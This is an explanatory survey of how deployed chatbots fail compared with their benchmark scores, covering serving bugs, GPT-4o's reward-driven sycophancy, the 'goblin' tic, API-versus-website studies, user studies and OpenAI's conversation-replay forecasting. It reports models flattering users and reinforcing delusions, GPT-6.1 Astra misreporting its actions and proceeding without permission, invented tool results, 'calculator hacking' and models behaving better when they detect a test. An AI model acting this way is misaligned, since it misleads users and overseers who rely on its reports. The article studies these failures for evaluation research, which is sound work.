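| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | Worse replies | August 5 to September 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug dropped likely tokens | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Unpredictable loss of quality | Late August to September 12 |

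The first fault initially sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On August 29, Anthropic changed how it distributed requests among its servers, which unintentionally increased that share. It peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the episode.

Even at a constant error rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, the errors clustered because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had one bad reply after another while others noticed nothing. Misrouting rates also varied by supplier, never exceeding 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service or 0.0004% through Google's.

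The third fault came from a shortcut in decoding. The software finds the most likely candidates for the next word, then draws one at random. On some of the chips, different steps of this calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which word was most likely, and that word was sometimes left off the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing that it had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed a second bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates.

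If the program lost the word "all" after the earlier textbook phrase "So long and thanks for", it could still sensibly choose "the". But if it lost a closing bracket in a line of code, nearly every alternative would be an error. Whether the bug appeared also depended on unrelated conditions, such as how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

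Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It said that these had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its replies, its expected score falls only to about 79.4%, which is within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made users' complaints harder to investigate.

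The company reversed the faulty changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve the public. A test of a separate copy of the model cannot detect misrouting in the live service.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces similar complaints in the spring of 2026 to three product changes, only one of which was a programming error. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, then reversed this on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to delete old reasoning on every later turn as well, and Claude became "forgetful and repetitive" until Anthropic fixed the bug on April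 10.

Claude still had the conversation and could continue the task, but it had lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the fault. The fault affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for the company to reproduce.

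The third change, on April 16, was a line in the system prompt that limited Claude to 100 words in most final replies and 25 words between steps. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20. It promised to run broad tests on every change to the prompt and to have more employees use the exact public version. None of the three changes affected the API, so anyone who tested Claude only through the API would have missed the problems.

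Users contributed much of the evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes one user's audit of 6,852 session files, which made a general complaint measurable. It also quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save money rather than to shorten waits. Anthropic's report mentions both shorter waits and lower costs to users, but outsiders can't check the company's motives.

Users may not know which model is answering them. In September 2026 a video circulated in which ChatGPT's voice mode said that "seventeen" contains three e's, even after spelling out all four, and that its underlying model was GPT-6. According to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a stronger one but had not done so. The video is therefore evidence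 about the product rather than GPT-6, though the user had no way to tell.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that worked as built but had learned to please people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people who had mental health problems or had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

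OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes replies that score well on a set of reward signals more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

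An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on expected thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w, the total is

reward = (1 − w) × main score + w × thumbs score

When the thumbs signal has a weight w of 0.1, the frank reply outscores the flattering one, 0.76 to 0.63. Raising w to 0.4 puts the flattering reply ahead, 0.72 to 0.64, even though users' opinions of the two replies have not changed. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights, and it called the thumbs signal one likely contributor to the flattery.

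Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some expert testers, who spend hours talking to every new model, said the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to check. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was already researching related problems and its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

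OpenAI released the model because its test results were good, despite a vague objection from its testers, and later called this the wrong decision. The results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the A/B tests counted thumbs-ups, which the model had just been trained to earn. BlenderBot's developers had the same problem when they used one contradiction detector both to choose the chatbot's replies and to grade them. The judgment of OpenAI's testers was more independent, even though they could not say exactly what was wrong.

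The company finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, a quick fix that couldn't remove what the model had learned in training. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions, let some users opt in to an early trial, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The company had expected this update to be subtle and had told users little about it, a separate mistake that the last promise addressed.

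In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Pearl's *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission. The decision suggests that behaviour can now block a release. But these dangers are more obvious than flattery, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if users loved a model and only a few testers had doubts.

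### The goblin habit

A reward can also teach a model a harmless habit that irritates users only when repeated. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, including "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed a few of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. These are relative increases, so they do not show how often an ordinary user would have seen either word. OpenAI did not find the increase especially alarming.

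The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that it was concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per reply with that setting as without it.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared replies to the same training problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy personality was higher for replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for those that didn't. The company had meant to reward a playful style, and a creature metaphor was apparently an easy way to get a high score.

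The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own text made this worse. Some highly rewarded replies contained goblins, some of the model's output became examples for later training, and that training made goblins more likely still. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also led OpenAI to identify raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

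Goblin mentions spread less evenly in public use. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* reports OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Mentions rose by 3,881% (about fortyfold) with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky and 453% with Cynical, but hardly changed with Professional and Efficient. An evaluation that used only Professional or Efficient might have missed the increase.

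OpenAI contrasted the habit with ordinary bugs, which lower a test score. A goblin metaphor does not make an answer wrong, and a judge who reads one reply may find it charming. The problem appears only when someone counts words across many replies or uses the chatbot every day. Human tests of the first BlenderBot had missed its stock phrases for much the same reason. OpenAI could have compared word counts between versions, perhaps by replaying real conversations before release, but someone would still have had to decide which changes mattered.

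The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed this when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the company added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. Christoph Riedl, a professor at Northeastern University, blamed the pressure on companies to release models quickly with limited capacity for testing. The long delay between a training decision and its visible effects also made the fault hard to correct.

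Suppressing a chatbot's habit can create the opposite problem. In *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name*, Keverenge (December 8, 2026) reported that some people had complained because ChatGPT no longer used their names unless they asked. OpenAI had instructed an earlier model to use names less often, and admitted that it had gone too far. The right frequency is a matter of taste, so a test that counted names could not have determined it.

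### What case reports can and cannot show

One authentic transcript proves that a failure can happen, but establishing the cause usually takes the developer's records or an experiment. Anthropic wrote code that reproduced its compiler bug and shared that code with the engineers who had developed the faulty method, and OpenAI compared rewards for replies with and without goblins. Microsoft's explanation of Sydney and Google's mention of a "looping bug" are much weaker evidence because neither company published anything that lets outsiders test them.

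Second-hand records can make a cause look more certain than it is. In August 2026 some users of Grok's website received gibberish, including one who asked for a PDF file and got several paragraphs of disconnected words. Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that journalists could not reproduce the fault and that xAI did not reply to a request for comment. Gizmodo reported that a post from the Grok account on X, which the chatbot writes, attributed the fault to a "rare temporary generation glitch". The same post said that xAI's status page showed no incident. Yet the AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok Chatbot Malfunctions, Sends Gibberish Responses to Users* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, says that xAI had acknowledged a temporary bug and that the problem was resolved. Researchers who rely on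 that entry could attribute the chatbot's guess to xAI.

Incident reports are even less useful for estimating how common a failure is. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* records the Gemini case as a single incident lasting from June to early August 2025. It summarises what users reportedly saw and what Google reportedly said, but not how many conversations went wrong. Google's own figure, less than 1% of traffic, is only an upper limit, which allows anything from a few failures to almost 10,000 per million requests. Of the developers' accounts, only Anthropic's report on its 2025 faults gives the share of requests affected at different times, and it does so in detail for only one of the three faults.

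The known cases are also not a random sample. Users quickly shared Sydney's threats and ChatGPT's gibberish because they were obviously strange. Claude's decline took weeks to confirm and the goblins took months, and a chatbot whose advice gets slightly worse may never become a known case. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the detailed cases because they published investigations. That doesn't show that their chatbots fail more often than those of companies that published nothing.

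## The same systems measured on benchmarks and in use

When a chatbot does well on a benchmark and badly in public, the two settings usually differ in their questions, users and judges, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference. A few studies hold most of these constant. They send the same prompt to a model by two routes, give the same questions to a model alone and to people using it, or replay real conversations on an unreleased model.

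### One prompt, two routes

For *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues at Stanford University tested seven systems, each through its API and its public chat website. The systems were two versions of ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking), three of Claude (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two settings of Gemini 3 Flash. The team used nine benchmarks: a shortened set of 858 questions covering six of them, 200 questions from each of two others, and 100 pairs of stories from the last. They ran every test five times each way between March and May 2026.

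The researchers tried to remove every difference except the route. They turned off memory and other personal settings, started each run with a fresh browser profile, and disabled web search and other tools. Gemini's search can't be turned off, so they began every Gemini prompt with a request not to use it. For each question, a program waited until all the sessions were ready and then submitted it by both routes within seconds, so an update was unlikely to come between the two. The same software stripped the formatting from all the replies and scored them.

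Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6 points. All seven systems scored higher through the API, with differences ranging from 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between API and website scores.

| Benchmark | What it tests | API score (%) | Website score (%) | Rank correlation |
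|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a sentence refers to | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
| BBQ | Stereotypes about social groups | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
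| AITA | Sycophancy | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |
| AA-Omniscience | Expert knowledge | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |

The largest gap between the API and the website was on AITA, the sycophancy test and the one closest to ordinary conversation. It is named after a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair has a story whose author the forum cleared and a reversed version in which the author is at fault. A model fails the pair if it sides with the author both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27% of the pairs through the API and 56% on the website. Without AITA, the average gap would be about 2.4 points. On BBQ, though, GPT-5.3 Instant did better on the website (93.9%) than through the API (91.5%).

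The website was also less consistent. Test–retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% on the website. Mismatches therefore rose from about 3 in 100 to about 5 in 100, which gives a clue to the kind of error involved. If a system answers a question correctly with probability p, and the runs are independent, then

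agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is 100% if the system always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, and falls only when the result varies. If the system gets a question right 90% of the time, agreement is 82%. At least some of the website's extra errors must have been intermittent, so a user who asked again might have got the right answer. The most extreme case was GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, where the score fell from 94% to 75% and agreement from 96% to 78%. The results varied so much between runs that the 19-point gap has a standard error of about five points.

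People choosing between products care more about the order of the systems than their exact scores, and the rank correlation between API and website results averaged only 0.52. It was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%. GPT-5.4 Thinking came second on MMLU through the API and sixth on the website, while Gemini 3 Flash Fast moved from sixth to second. But the MMLU set had only 96 questions, each worth about one point, so systems this close together can change places by chance. The low correlation is therefore stronger evidence that a one-point lead means little than that using the website changes the ranking.

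### Attempts to imitate the website

To imitate the website, Wang and colleagues added the website's hidden system prompts to API requests for five systems. They used publicly circulated copies, which may have been incomplete or out of date. Test–retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the website's level, so the system prompts may explain much of the website's inconsistency.

The prompts did not explain the lower scores. The paper reports an average gap, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The individual results in its appendix give smaller averages, about 3.8 and 4.2 points, which also show no improvement. On AITA, the prompt raised the API score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 79% to 88%, further from its website score of 68%. It lowered the API score of Gemini 3 Flash Fast from 86% to 56%, well below its website score of 67%. Varying the temperature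 and top-p settings for four models on two benchmarks had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight tests.

The study can't identify the cause of the gap. Companies don't reveal exactly which trained network answers on the website, so the team matched each product with the closest API model, and some of the gap may come from comparing two different networks. The study also used self-contained test questions rather than conversations. To make the comparison fair, the team turned off features that many people use, such as memory and search.

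According to the paper's main text, every question was asked in a new chat, but according to an appendix, all 200 BBQ questions were asked in a single session, with the earlier conversation attached to later questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT scored about the same in an extra test that sent each question in a fresh request, so the shared session probably made little difference on BBQ.

Wang and colleagues also compare the gap to downgrading a model by a full version, but this comparison overstates the gap. Through the API, the scores of GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, but each version scored higher on some benchmarks, and the newer version had the lower overall average (84.7% against 86.0%).

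### Delusional conversations by both routes

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in longer conversations to test how readily ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. They used each of 14 opening messages, on subjects such as secret weather control and signs hidden in everyday noise, to start one 20-turn conversation with each model, GPT-4o and GPT-5, by each route, for a total of 56 conversations. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who would follow ChatGPT into delusion but not lead the way. Research assistants copied messages to and from the website by hand.

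Two assistants graded every reply. They gave each instance of a behaviour one to three points according to its strength, and a reply could contain several instances. The table gives the average points per reply.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, website | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforces a delusion | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Raises the emotional or narrative stakes | 3.01 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
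| Flatters the user | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pushes back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggests outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, the opposite of the general pattern in the Stanford study. GPT-5 was about equally likely to reinforce a delusion either way, and most of its other differences between the two were small compared with their margins of error. An API test would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, showing an 85% drop in delusion reinforcement when the drop on the website was 70%. Whether a model behaves worse through the API or on the website depends on the model and the behaviour.

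The website versions of the two models behaved similarly for the first few turns but differed sharply in the second half of the conversation, so a test of three or four turns would have found little difference between them. GPT-4o suggested outside help most often at turn 4 and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on. One assistant noted that GPT-4o had recommended professional help early in a conversation but began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. In another conversation, about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower's memo and then a fake official denial.

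The results also depended on the test date. The researchers compared their API results for GPT-5 from early October 2025 with a run of the same 14 openings in mid-August. In August, bad behaviour was about ten times as common as good behaviour, but by October good behaviour clearly outweighed bad. OpenAI describes this API model as a pointer to whatever version ChatGPT currently uses, so it is supposed to change. Even so, anyone relying on the August score in October would have been badly misled.

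These figures are imprecise because each condition had only 14 conversations. The two assistants' grades correlated at only 0.41, although the main results were the same whichever grader the researchers used. The researchers also instructed the simulated user never to end the conversation, so the scores do not estimate how often ChatGPT reinforces delusions among the public.

### Test questions answered with a chatbot's help

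No member of the public took part in either of those studies. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested models both alone and with human users. Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of 396 MMLU questions on math, physics and moral judgement 50 times on their own. In the main study, 650 paid online workers answered three questions by themselves and nine with the help of one of these models, labelled only "AI Chatbot" on screen. The workers had to send it at least one message but could otherwise use it as they liked, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. The main study and two pilot studies produced 7,336 conversations in total.

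Benchmarks usually let a model reply only with the letter of its answer. Scores in this format were a poor guide to how well people did with the model's help, differing from people's scores by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could answer in their own words, the average difference fell to 10 points. About half of the apparent gap between benchmark and use therefore came from the answer format, which testers can easily change.

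Part of the difference between benchmark results and results in use is harder to remove. The accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama differed by 25 points when the models answered alone, but the accuracy of people using them differed by only 9 points, or 5 points if people had first tried each question themselves. On math questions, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o by itself. The benchmark also predicted poorly which questions users would get wrong. The correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was about 0.45, whereas chance variation alone would have left it between 0.88 and 0.94.

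Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. Only 34% resembled the benchmark, meaning the user typed the question almost word for word, the model answered it, and the user submitted that answer. To find out what went wrong, the researchers selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that its users had got wrong.

| What the model told the user | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama 3.1 8B (116 conversations) |
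|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

In most of these conversations, the model never gave the user the answer it had given the testers every time. The user's first real message was usually not a close copy of the question and often left out something the model needed, such as a number. Experiments in which a simulated user revealed a request piece by piece produced a similar drop.

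Conversation also helped with some questions. When a model nearly always got a question wrong alone but its users got it right, the model had given the user the correct answer in almost half of the conversations, so something in the user's wording had improved its reply. People who answered a question before using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. A benchmark of the model alone can't measure either effect.

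### Medical advice with and without a user

The gap was much larger in a study of medical self-assessment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom short descriptions of illnesses and asked them to imagine being the patient, name the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web) or a control group, which could use whatever they normally would and mostly chose search engines or health websites. Each group gave 600 answers.

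| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People with a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. The models alone nearly always named one, so the knowledge must have been lost somewhere in the conversation.

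The transcripts show roughly where the accuracy was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so about 26 percentage points were lost because no relevant condition came up. At least 34 more were lost because one came up but the user left it out of the final answer. The choice was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were relevant, little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

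Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out important details, and the user supplied more later in only 7 of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. The models could also give different advice to people who described the same symptoms. Two users sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

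Neither of the tests without human participants predicted these failures. The researchers collected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them while its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients did much better than real people, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten attempts at choosing a course of action were right or all ten were wrong. The simulated patients' success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of the human participants.

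Chang and colleagues found that simulated users also succeeded too often, but that training the simulator on real conversations helped. On questions the simulator had not seen, training raised the correlation between its accuracy and real users' accuracy from about 0.4 to about 0.64. For Llama, however, the simulator added little, because testing the model alone, with answers in its own words, had already given a correlation of 0.61.

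Both studies used models from 2024. Current assistants may be better at asking for missing details and at explaining which of several possibilities is most likely. The medical study also ran its models through the API and its own chat window, without the instructions and filters of a commercial product, and its participants were not actually ill. Its percentages therefore do not describe today's assistants. But its finding that a model can answer correctly when tested alone and still fail to convey the answer to a user applies to any test that leaves out the user.

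### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can't recruit a thousand people to test every update, but it does have records of what real users wrote to the last model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that uses them. The technical paper, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sets out the steps:

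1. Take a random sample of recent conversations and remove identifying information.
2. Cut each one off just after a message from the user.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the new replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and have a language model count the known kinds.
5. After release, count the same things in real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

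The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, fabricated facts and false claims to have finished a task. One of the 20, claiming first-hand experience of the physical world, resembles BlenderBot 3's claim to be a plumber. They had no category for repetition, self-contradiction or ordinary flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

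Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 99% of conventional evaluations. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not quite as independent as "preregistered" suggests. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it improved the method and registered a second set on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, the team corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing the forecasts with. Both corrections made its method look less successful.

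### The accuracy of the forecasts

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a problem will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their replay method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts" test, which uses real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave and covers 9 of the 20 categories. Over three releases, a problem's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

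That comparison somewhat overstates replay's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts predicted no change. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, replay was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, each method was right in 7 of the 9 categories.

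Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The researchers measured the error as a factor:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is the error if the forecast is 15 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate is 10. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

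| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of a tool | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
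| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is an impressive success, since the method predicted that the problem would triple. The last row is a serious failure, since calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. In calculator hacking, the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the software that ran the replay and the software that served the public. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5 without those differences. The mismatch resembles the gap between the API and the chat website, except that OpenAI can inspect and correct both systems.

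A good forecast should also beat the assumption that nothing will change. The team had predicted that replay would do so for GPT-5.4, but the results didn't support this. Replay was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. In the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8. OpenAI emphasises this group because large changes matter most for a launch decision. But assuming no change is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for these categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be. Replay is probably most useful as a warning that something may have changed, to be followed by closer testing.

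### Rare failures and public conversations

Replay can find only failures common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, if failures are independent, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one. A failure that occurs once in ten million replies has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. ChatGPT's users send billions of messages a day, so such a failure would still happen hundreds of times a day.

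Unfamiliar failures are harder to find because nobody has written instructions for counting them. The team's search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. That is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they checked. Their search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, assuming it would detect anything that occurred at least ten times in the sample.

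Only a developer has recent private conversations, so the researchers also tried the method with 100,000 older ones from the public WildChat collection. The average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When this reasoning was hidden from the grader, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the categories that depend on it, but the difference could be due to chance.

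These results are good enough for an outside group to look for large problems, but not to rank similar models with confidence. They may be worse for other companies' products, because WildChat came from ChatGPT users and the team tested only OpenAI's models. An outside group could not check its forecasts after a release unless the developer published the real rates.

### Failures that build up over many turns

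Replay can test how a new model continues a long conversation, for example after a user's fortieth message, but the older model wrote all the earlier replies. The method therefore doesn't show how the conversation would have gone if the new model had written those replies too.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each reply from a new model has a 2% chance of endorsing a user's delusion, and that once the model has done so it continues for the rest of the conversation. If the older model never endorsed delusions, every replayed conversation starts clean, and the forecast is 2%. In a live conversation, the chance that the model has begun to endorse the delusion by reply k is

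1 − 0.98ᵏ

The rate reaches 33% at the twentieth reply and averages 19% over all 20 replies, more than nine times the forecast. The forecast may instead be too high if the older model was the worse one, because the new model then inherits conversations that it would never have produced.

Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. This is plausible for average rates, because most conversations are too short for much to build up. It may not hold for the small number of very long conversations in which the worst harm seems to occur. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the records of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages, and this was much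 more common in longer conversations. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5 began alike and then diverged, is more controlled evidence that short tests can miss behavior that appears later in a conversation.

The GPT-5.4 forecasts are consistent with this concern but don't confirm it. The actual rate of encouraging emotional reliance, which plausibly develops over time, was three times the forecast. But the rate of fabricated facts, which can occur in a single reply, was also 2.5 times the forecast, so mismatched software could explain both gaps.

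A more direct test would let the new model write every reply from the start. This requires a simulated user, and the simulated patients in the medical study show how misleading an untrained simulator can be. A trial release to a small group of real users avoids that problem, but the developer would still need to examine the longest conversations separately, because the many short ones would hide them in an overall average.

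## What a benchmark score can and cannot establish

OpenAI could replay real conversations because it owned the logs and the software, but most published scores come from testing a model by itself. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that no amount of such testing can establish how a product will behave. They write about alignment, roughly how well a system does what people want and need from it, but their argument applies equally to self-contradiction or repetition.

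### One model, two clinical tools

They write a product's behaviour as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the trained model, S is the software around it (such as the system prompt, memory and search tools), and C is the context of use, including who the users are, what they are doing and who supervises them.

Their example is a pair of clinical tools built on the same model. Tool A passes each question straight to the model and returns its first answer. Tool B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies first. If someone asks about a drug interaction, tool A answers the question as worded, while tool B points out the missing information and won't commit itself until it has it. In symbols,

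f(M, S_A, C) ≠ f(M, S_B, C)

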